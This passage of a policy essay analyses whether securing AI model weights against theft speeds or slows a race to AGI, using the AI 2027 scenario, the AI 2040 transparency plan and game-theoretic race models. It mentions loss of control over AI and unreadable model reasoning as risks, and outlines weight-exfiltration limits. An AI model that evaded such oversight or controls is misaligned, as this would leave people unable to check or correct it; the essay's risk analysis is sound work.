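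The consequences of a theft also depend on how fast AI progresses. In the story, AIs go from automating coding to superintelligence in about nine months. AI 2027 says that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Slower progress would give OpenBrain more time to reopen the gap after a theft using its extra computing power, and give the labs more time to improve their security. Lifland told AXRP that changing the pace would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed it little even as they worked on their separate forecasts.

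### What they have revised

A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for AGI, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Those estimates first moved further away and then closer again. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means an AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the group's estimates slightly again. Mid-2028 is more than a year later than in the story, but it still falls around or before the time when the SL5 task force hopes to be ready.

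The best labs are probably at about SL3 in late 2026, as OpenBrain was in the story. But the measured gap between American and Chinese public models is about three months, compared with six in the story. If that reflects the real gap, a theft would erase a smaller American lead.

The AI Futures Project has also reconsidered the idea of one dominant American company. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant in which two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain. The group considered this closer to the situation at the start of 2026. Even with China kept out, OpenBrain would have at most a month to spare.

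The group's recommendations have changed the most. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had published a new plan, AI 2040, under which the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, delaying superintelligence until about 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would keep weights inside data centres built to resist theft by states, because a leak would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments would be public. To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights among this information, the plan would limit the outgoing connection to about one megabyte a second and publish everything that passed through it. At that speed, even a thief using the whole connection would need about 29 days to extract a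 file the size of Agent-2, compared with less than two hours in the story.

The plan extends Habryka's point about fear to research methods. Many researchers agree that it helps safety when a model reasons in language people can read. Yet each company has a reason to work on faster, unreadable alternatives, because it expects its competitors to do so. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody was seriously pursuing them. It would also gain little by pursuing them itself, because its rivals would get the results immediately.

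The authors prefer openness partly because they expect secrecy to work badly. They estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under their open plan, about 47% if researchers worked behind a security barrier but could still go home, and about 14% if researchers lived on site and couldn't communicate with the outside. They call these very rough guesses and say that they are not security experts. If the guesses are about right, a lab that accepts anything short of confinement will lose almost half its secrets, and the public will still be unable to check its safety claims. The authors also consider bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

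A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that the plan overstates how much sharing would discourage research, because being first to use a method is an advantage even when everyone can read about it. The commenter also worried that people could use published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous. *AI 2040* proposes to protect against leaked methods mainly by limiting how many new ones anybody develops, which requires the agreement with China. Without that agreement, an American lab that published its methods would be giving them to competitors who had promised nothing in return.

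## The argument that theft discourages racing

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* relies on companies putting less effort into research when their rivals will get the results immediately. The same reasoning can be used to argue against securing model weights. Suppose two states are racing to build AGI and each can steal the other's models. The loser can expect to get AGI soon after the winner, which makes winning less valuable and losing less frightening. A state that secures its weights makes its own victory more valuable and its rival's defeat worse, which gives both a reason to hurry.

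Aschenbrenner's four premises leave out this drawback of security. He takes the pressure to race as given and asks how much room for caution a lead creates. If the argument that theft discourages racing is right, the measures that protect the lead also increase the pressure to race.

### Two extreme worlds

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain profit or military advantage from training one. Only a rich group that thought AGI would be good for everyone, and was willing to fund it as philanthropy, would build it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate all the others, so they would have a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world is somewhere in between, because states can almost certainly steal from the leading labs and most private individuals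 can't. Jordan argues that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive, because fewer people can steal what the investment produced.

Habryka likewise saw less reason to race for a lead that rivals can steal. He thought that giving labs better "moats", the business term for whatever keeps competitors from catching up, could bring AGI substantially closer.

Jordan probably exaggerates how little anyone would invest in the insecure world. Governments pay for basic research that other countries can read, because their own citizens benefit too. A state might likewise pay for an AGI that everyone will copy if it expects enough new medicines or economic growth at home. But each state would rather wait and copy someone else's model than build the first one, so AGI would come later and nobody would need to cut corners to beat a rival by a month.

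Jordan acknowledges that the two extremes also leave out misuse. He thinks the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about criminals or terrorists getting a dangerous model. He adds that if security were obviously hopeless, companies might decide not to create dangerous capabilities, knowing that others would misuse them. The events of 2026 give little support to that idea, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its hacking abilities and the risk that a determined state could steal its weights.

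### The incentive as a formula

Let W be the value of winning the race and keeping the model to oneself, L the value of losing and getting nothing, and S the value to each side if both end up with the model. The loser manages to steal the winner's weights with probability q. On average, the two sides can then expect:

- Winner: (1 − q)W + qS
- Loser: (1 − q)L + qS

The term qS appears in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving a gap between winning and losing of (1 − q)(W − L). This gap is W − L if theft never works and zero if it always works.

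Take some invented numbers: W = 10, L = 0, S = 6 and q = 0.5. The winner can expect 8 and the loser 3, so the gap falls from 10 to 5. If instead only B can steal, A expects 8 if it wins and 0 if it loses, while B expects 10 if it wins and 3 if it loses.

| Whose weights the other side can steal | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 10 | 10 |
| Only A's | 8 | 7 |
| Only B's | 7 | 8 |
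| Both | 5 | 5 |

If both sides start out vulnerable and A secures its weights, A's gap rises from 5 to 7 and B's rises from 5 to 8, so A's security increases B's eagerness to win more than A's own. In general, A's gap grows by q(W − S), because A no longer has to share a victory, and B's grows by q(S − L), because B can no longer avoid defeat by stealing A's weights. Security therefore mostly raises the rival's incentive to win when sharing is nearly as good as winning, and mostly raises the owner's when sharing is nearly as bad as losing.

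Whether a side races also depends on how much racing helps and what drawbacks it has. Suppose racing raises a side's chance of winning by 30 percentage points but has drawbacks that total 2, including the greater danger of an accident. Racing is then worthwhile with a gap of 10, where the benefit is 3, but not with a gap of 5, where it is 1.5. If only one side is vulnerable, the gaps are 7 and 8 and the benefits are 2.1 and 2.4, so both sides would still race. On these numbers, theft stops the race only if both sides are vulnerable.

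The formula also treats the race as a contest for one model, but each model helps to build the next. Theft discourages racing only when the stolen model is the final one, which would give its owner a decisive advantage. Stealing an earlier model just narrows the gap between the leader and the follower. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 narrows the gap, but the winner will still be able to keep the final model to itself because OpenBrain secures its later models. The argument therefore works only if security stays weak until the end of the race and both sides expect it to. Greenblatt expects the US government to secure the labs before then.

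### Theft in a payoff table

A more detailed version of the argument appears in a paper about whether racing serves a country's own interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the view that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to take control over everyone else. They represent that view with a table of payoffs for two states and then revise it as their argument proceeds. The payoffs to one state are as follows:

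| Outcome | View in favour of racing | With the risks of a race | With doubts about the winner's advantage | With the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The starting payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each state does better by racing, though both would prefer that neither raced. Adding the risks of a race, such as losing control of AI or starting a nuclear war, makes the outcome worse for both, but each still does better by racing.

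Theft is one reason the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state may need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, for example at capability level 30 against a rival's 15, rather than one level ahead. Such a gap is hard to open if the rival can keep stealing the leader's weights and has the skill to run and improve them. Rivals can also narrow the gap through distillation, or sabotage the leader's project.

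They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but their numbers show only that it is no longer strictly dominant. If the other state holds back, racing and holding back now both yield 3. If the other state races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state unsure what its rival will do would still race.

The table also leaves out what the thief gains. It lowers the payoff for winning to account for theft, but it still gives 0 to a state that holds back while its rival races, even though that state could steal the rival's model. If the chance of theft raised that payoff above 1, holding back would be the better response to a rival that races. Theft would then discourage racing more than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables suggest, as long as the state that held back could rely on stealing the model.

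In the final table, cooperation makes the biggest difference. The payoff when neither state races rises to 5, because states that cooperate can reduce the dangers of AI together without increasing the risk of war. Each state now does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. Taken at face value, though, the numbers imply that a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. If perfect security restored the payoff for racing alone to 4, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Restraint requires more trust with perfect security in this example, but the two states can still choose it.

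### Why investors pay anyway

Jordan noticed that his own argument seemed to conflict with how investors were behaving. If several governments would immediately steal any AGI, nobody should invest much in building one, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build AGI. He was equally puzzled that anyone pays to develop open-source models, which their makers give away.

Investors have since put in much more. A $65 billion funding round in 2026 valued Anthropic at just under $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. In November the company sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic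 prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

Perhaps investors ignore theft, even though Anthropic warned them about it. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). It also warns that distillation could let competitors offer similar products at lower cost. But these warnings are easy to miss. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Buyers could have known about the danger, but the prospectus doesn't show whether they took it into account.

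Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for open-weight competitors, which anyone can see. For customers, the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured is similar to having every closed model stolen and published four months later. Yet customers paid Anthropic about $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, it would take in about $22 billion during a four-month lead. A lab can evidently earn a lot before the copies arrive, and do so again with its next model.

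However, current profits explain only a small part of the share price. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter, which works out to about $7.4 billion in operating profit a year. The shares valued the company at around 200 times that amount, so investors must expect either enormous growth or a long series of short leads.

Investors may also be paying for assets that a thief can't copy. Stealing a model doesn't give the thief its customers, and a company that openly sold a stolen model in the United States would probably end up in court. The thief would also need chips to run the model for millions of people. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much capacity the company had already contracted for 2027 and 2028, since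 Anthropic can't sell its product without that capacity.

We can add this to the formula by letting u be the share of the gap between winning and losing that theft can't remove, including whatever the winner earns before the theft. The gap then becomes (1 − q(1 − u))(W − L). If u is 0.6 in the earlier illustration, a 50% chance of theft reduces the gap from 10 to 8 instead of 5, and certain theft reduces it to 6. The part of the gap that theft can't remove could also explain why companies develop open-weight models. They give up exclusive control of the weights, but they can still sell computing power or services and attract researchers.

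We can't tell from the share price how much each explanation contributes. Customer revenue is the best evidence, because it shows that a lab can sell a model at large scale while slightly older equivalents are free. But it doesn't show what would happen if a competitor could copy each new model on its release day.

Some of the investment may still depend on the kind of prize Jordan had in mind. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A foreign state's ability to steal the result would do little to calm that fear, because losing to another American lab would be about as bad either way. Anthropic presumably can't plan to steal OpenAI's model if OpenAI succeeds first, though it may be able to hire people who know how OpenAI built it.

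### Firms and states

The argument is stronger for states than for companies because they want different things from AI. A government that fears domination cares less about customers than about whether its rival alone has a powerful model. If it can steal that model, its army and intelligence services can use it without selling anything. Theft can therefore remove much more of what a state would gain by winning than of what a company would gain, and a losing state can hope to benefit from theft in ways a losing company usually can't.

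Computing power limits this effect for states too. If X's fivefold advantage in Levin's example is enough for military dominance even after the theft, X still has a strong reason to race. The theft reduces X's incentive only to the extent that having the model matters more than having the chips.

Governments also have to act on their beliefs about whether theft will work. The leader's officials will probably have some faith in their own security. Even with good spies, the follower's officials may hesitate to bet the country's survival on one future operation. Suppose the true chance of theft is 50%, but both sides assume it is 20%. They will act as though the gap were 8, and on the earlier numbers they will race, although a correct estimate would have led them to hold back. If the theft then succeeds, both will have accepted the downsides of racing for a prize they end up sharing.

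Frontier models also come mainly from companies, which are funded by investors and customers. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited governments' relatively small investment in cutting-edge AI as one reason to think a race to AGI hadn't started. The risk of theft can't discourage governments that aren't yet trying to win, and it doesn't seem to have discouraged companies from trying.

The best labs are probably already around SL3 on RAND's security scale. That level protects against the thieves most likely to hurt a company's sales, so moving to SL4 or SL5 would mostly add protection against states. This would probably add little to a company's commercial reasons to race. Its effect on governments depends on whether they had been counting on theft. A country that expected to steal the leader's final model would have to start racing once the leader secured it, while a country that never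 trusted its spies to get it would already be racing.

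## A model in which the size of the lead sets the level of safety

Security can lengthen the leader's lead, but it can also give the follower more reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) offers a simple way to compare the two effects. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, long before any lab had a frontier model worth stealing, and later models of AI races still build on it.

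### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so raising s by 0.1 hurts a team's chances as much as lowering c by 0.1.

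The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk, because the race ends before they finish.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

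They assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Teams might reach it by each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts, until no team gains from cutting further.

The equilibrium depends on whether teams know every team's capability (public information), only their own (private information), or not even their own (no information). Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

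The model allows any number of teams, and adding teams usually increases the danger, but two are enough to show how the size of the lead affects safety.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher than the follower's by D, and the leader chooses a safety level of s. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below s − D. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − D, which is also the payoff it can expect. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

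s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can get without losing the race, which is D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team's safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as a special case of a more general model, in which the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's.

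With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it can expect 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by losing. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win with a level of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.42 it could expect from losing. So the leader stays at 0.5 and wins, and there is still a 50% chance of disaster.

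D is a lab's lead divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. If that delay is six months, a three-month lead gives a D of 0.5, and full safety is possible if enmity is no higher than 0.5. If the delay is a year, the same lead gives a D of 0.25, and an enmity of 0.5 allows a safety level of only 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss theft, so applying their formula to security is only an illustration. Suppose security doubles the lead, doubles the follower's enmity, or does both:

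| Effect of security | Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Makes losing worse | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Does both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Aschenbrenner argues that security increases the lead, D, while Jordan argues that it increases enmity, e. Under the formula, both can be right about the direction of the effect they describe. If safety is below 1, security makes the outcome safer when it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

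### Does the lead grow faster than the enmity?

Only the follower's enmity appears in the derivation, because the leader is trying to stop the follower from undercutting it. The leader's security affects that enmity by removing the follower's hope of stealing the winning model.

In the earlier invented example, each side has a 50% chance of stealing the other's model, so the follower can expect 8 from winning and 3 from losing. If winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, losing is worth 0.375, and the follower's enmity is 0.625. Once the leader secures its model, the follower gets nothing by losing, so its enmity rises to 1. The leader's D would then have to grow by 60% to keep safety at the same level.

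Preventing a theft could easily add more than that. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 cuts OpenBrain's lead from six months to two, so preventing it would have roughly tripled the lead. Enmity would have to triple to cancel that gain, and since it can't exceed 1 in this model, it can triple only if it starts at a third or less. With these numbers, security helps unless the rivals didn't much mind losing in the first place.

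But D depends on thefts of earlier models, while e depends on the hope of stealing the final one. The safest combination would be strong protection for the early models and a final model that everyone expects to leak. It is hard to see how a leader could arrange this, or why a follower would believe that the final model would leak.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity directly, by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing technology may also shorten the lead, whereas security may lengthen it but increase enmity. If sharing halves both the lead (D) and enmity (e), safety stays the same. Agreeing on aims doesn't require the leader to give up any of its lead.

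### What happens when rivals know where they stand

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
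| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher µ makes the race safer because the teams' capabilities tend to be further apart, so cutting corners is less likely to change the winner. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If there are two teams, each then thinks it has an even chance of winning, and neither can respond to news that it is weak or that its rival is close.

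The comparison between private and public information is closer. With private information, a team takes big risks only if its own capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. With public information, even a strong leader takes big risks if the follower is close behind.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.7 and enmity is 0.4. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, it chooses 0.25 against a follower at 0.6, 0.5 against one at 0.5, and full safety against one at 0.3. In general, the two-team formulas imply that publishing capabilities makes the winner safer when the leader's capability is more than 1 + e times the follower's, where e is enmity.

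Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend secrecy only in some conditions, and they add that it can get in the way of building trust.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the original model, so a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain. A number they call decisiveness, m, determines how much the score matters. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model behaves like the original.

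Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting safety is less attractive when it only slightly improves the chance of winning. Luck also changes how information affects safety. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when m was below 6, and more dangerous above that. When the race depends a lot on luck, a leader has less reason to cut safety in response to a close follower, while a follower that learns it is far behind still has a reason to give up the race.

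Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and American officials could forecast how long the work would take. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities would help early in a race but could be dangerous near the end, when a close follower would know exactly how much it could gain by cutting corners on safety.

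Their example of private information is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. In 1961, when it had 40 intercontinental missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

This shows how a leader can race because it thinks it is behind. But the United States went on to build more than a thousand missiles by 1965, after it had learned that it was ahead, so ignorance may explain why the build-up started but can't explain most of the missiles.

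### When disaster is worse than losing

In the original model, a rival's victory can be at most as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, many governments would presumably rather lose the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the harm from a disaster exceed the benefit of winning. Some of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, for now, on developing superintelligence.

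In this model, each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. The winner depends on the capability gap and luck, and racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses. The "winner's advantage" replaces enmity and also ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a disaster is twice as bad as winning safely is good, the winner's advantage is at its maximum and luck plays only a small part. With a lead of 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that both states race and the chance of disaster is 15%. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing. The follower then has a 38% chance of winning, so the chance of disaster is about 6%. With a lead of 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to about 1%.

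This supports protecting a lead, since the leader chooses caution without an agreement and even though it might lose. But reducing the winner's advantage also works well. If that advantage falls from 1 to 0.5 while the lead stays at 0.1, both states pause. If security then doubles both the lead, to 0.2, and the winner's advantage, to 1, safety would stay the same in the older model. In this model, the follower goes back to racing, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 6%.

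A longer lead can be dangerous if the follower is desperate. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a fairly capable follower may gamble on an unsafe technology if the rivals are highly hostile. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up. By contrast, the follower's recklessness adds no risk in Armstrong and colleagues' public-information race, because the follower never wins.

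Theft could also let the loser cause a disaster, since it would then have a powerful model to run. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are more dangerous when the loser's safety also affects the overall risk, partly because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Security would help here by leaving fewer developers with a dangerous model, whatever its effect on the lead.

### Time, bargaining and mistakes

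The original model doesn't represent time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, class it as a static game, in which developers choose once and can't respond later. A real leader could pause, watch the follower approach and start again. It could also use its lead to get further ahead, but in the model chance fixes D at the start. Real labs also gain from finishing sooner even if nobody overtakes them, and the newer model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes this.

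The teams in the model can't bargain either. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could move the teams away from a dangerous equilibrium, but don't model any. *The IAEA Solution* describes one possible deal, in which the follower gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The size of the lead partly determines whether such a deal can prevent a race, so changing the lead may affect safety by making a deal more or less likely to work, as well as by changing the fear of being undercut.

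In the public version, everyone also knows the exact lead. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, but the leader thinks it is only 0.1 ahead. It will choose a safety level of 0.25, when its real lead would have allowed 0.5. If it thinks it is 0.4 ahead, it will choose full safety. A follower that keeps its usual safety level of 0.3 will then win, with a 70% chance of disaster. A follower that noticed the leader's caution could win with a safety level of almost 0.8, so the danger depends on what the follower knows about both the leader's plans and the leader's capability.

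A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a LessWrong post, doubted that any game-theoretic model could give reliable insight into the problem. That seems right if the aim is to predict what a particular lab will do. The formula is more useful for checking whether an argument has left something out. For example, an argument for security is incomplete if it considers only that security lengthens the lead.

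Finally, all safety work in the model slows a team down, but some real safety work doesn't. A commenter on *AI Arms Race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, noted that developers already have a reason to make a system safe where this also makes it work better. Gan assumes that a lab normally gains about half of its safety knowledge without setting aside computing power for it. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), worries that greater openness could make competition so tight that the winner can't use any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. Teams in a tied race could still use methods that do neither.

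Speeding up safety work also helps a leader with only a short lead. If full precautions take three months instead of six, a three-month lead gives a D of 1 instead of 0.5. The leader can then take full precautions at any level of enmity the model allows, and the follower has lost nothing that would make it more eager to race.

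## How many developers security leaves in the race

The examples of the race model so far had two teams, regardless of the leader's security. Theft can add more teams, because a group that could never have trained a frontier model may still be able to copy one.

Better security stops the weakest thieves first, so a lab that moves up RAND's scale shuts out small imitators long before it shuts out a rival state. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the West's AI projects, predicts the same pattern for a merger. The merged project's weights would be harder to steal, but China is among the most capable thieves and would try harder than before. The merger would probably do more to keep the weights from other thieves than from China.

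### Whether a thief can compete

A crime syndicate that steals a model to write malware is dangerous, but it gives OpenAI little reason to train its next model sooner. A thief adds to the race only if it builds a better model, or at least runs the stolen one on a large scale.

Habryka thought this ruled out small groups of thieves, who would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power to do anything dangerous with a stolen model and would struggle to keep that secret. He was unsure how much dangerous uses would cost. Another participant replied that a terrorist needs only one recipe for a biological weapon, which a model can produce for almost nothing. Both may be right, since generating a few answers costs far less than running thousands of copies on AI research for months.

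The expensive part is getting cheaper fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The fall is steepest, about 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches the score. If Habryka's thief needed $300 million, a 13-fold annual fall would reduce this to $23 million after one year and less than $2 million after two. The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost fell about 25-fold a year on one set of maths questions and threefold on another.

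But a thief doesn't get the whole reduction in cost. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which may be a new model. In their best example, OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and a later model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did equally well for 0.04 cents. A stolen model stays the same size, so unless the thief can make a smaller model from it, the cost of running it falls mainly with the price of computing power, which falls far more slowly.

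Others will probably make the smaller model anyway. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. For a small group, then, theft is mostly a way to get a capability some months early, and security can delay that group only until an open-weight model catches up.

Cheap capability also doesn't bring the follower closer to the leader, because the leader's costs are falling too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues for this reason that open models threaten the frontier companies less than they seem to. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, so they don't become frontier labs. A thief without large data centres would be in the same position.

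China has AI data centres too, though they are smaller than America's. Huawei's in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Comparing single sites is little guide to each country's total capacity. Chinese companies also get chips that export controls are supposed to keep from them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

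Model theft probably adds many users but very few competitors, mainly China's labs, which would catch up on capability but not on hardware. This could change if a stolen model can do AI research without much human help, because the thief would no longer need a large staff. Even then, the thief's chips would limit how many copies it could run.

### What the race models predict

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for any number of teams. With an enmity of 0.5, they imply the following chances of disaster:

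| Maximum capability µ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and this lead shrinks as more teams join. It averages a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five.

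Adding teams lowers the risk instead of raising it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and in a large field the winner is unlikely to be weak. When µ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

The public-information case suggests judging security by whether it keeps a thief from ending up second, where it would affect the leader's safety, rather than third, where it would not. A thief with enough computing power could easily take second place, since it starts with the leader's own model.

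In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that a race is most dangerous with two developers and becomes safer with each additional one. In his model, developers choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but if even one developer loosens them past some unknown point, it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Otherwise, the developers compete for a prize, and those with stronger technology have better odds of winning.

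In a crowded field, a developer gains less by loosening its restrictions, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat everyone else, but a catastrophe would hurt it just as much. Suppose a catastrophe would do a developer twice as much harm as winning would do it good, each developer's odds of winning are proportional to its strength, and risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Polborn's formula then gives a 9.1% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 8.7% with three and 6.8% with five, while a single developer takes no risk because it has nobody to beat.

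In Polborn's model, how much the third developer wants to win affects the risk more than whether it is in the race at all. Every developer ends up as reckless as the one that most wants to win, because holding back alone lowers a developer's odds of winning without making anyone safer. If the third developer values the prize twice as highly as the others do, shutting it out lowers the risk from 14.3% to 9.1%. Shutting out a third developer like the other two raises the risk slightly, from 8.7% to 9.1%.

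Polborn assumes that nobody would accept a coin toss between winning and catastrophe, which seems reasonable. His formula is less reliable when the odds of winning depend heavily on strength, because it shows only that developers wouldn't gain from small changes. If the odds depend on the cube of strength and the prize is worth a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, one of five developers would gain by loosening its restrictions by a fifth, and the predicted calm would break down. The model also assumes that all developers share one danger point. If each can make its own mistakes, the chance of disaster rises with the number of developers.

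Polborn later co-wrote a paper in which more competition is worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which its firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

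In that model, extra resources always speed firms up, but they also make AGI safer if the market is below the critical size. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the rest, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety.

A foreign thief brings its own chips and engineers, so it doesn't split a fixed pool of resources. The model applies better to security's domestic side effects. If SL5 is too expensive for small labs and the large ones take over their computing power, the model suggests that the industry would put more of its resources into safety.

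### The parts of the pressure to race

Gan estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from competition. In the model, three identical labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The period starts when AI automates the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. A lab's "hurdle" is how much an extra month must reduce the danger for the lab to accept the delay.

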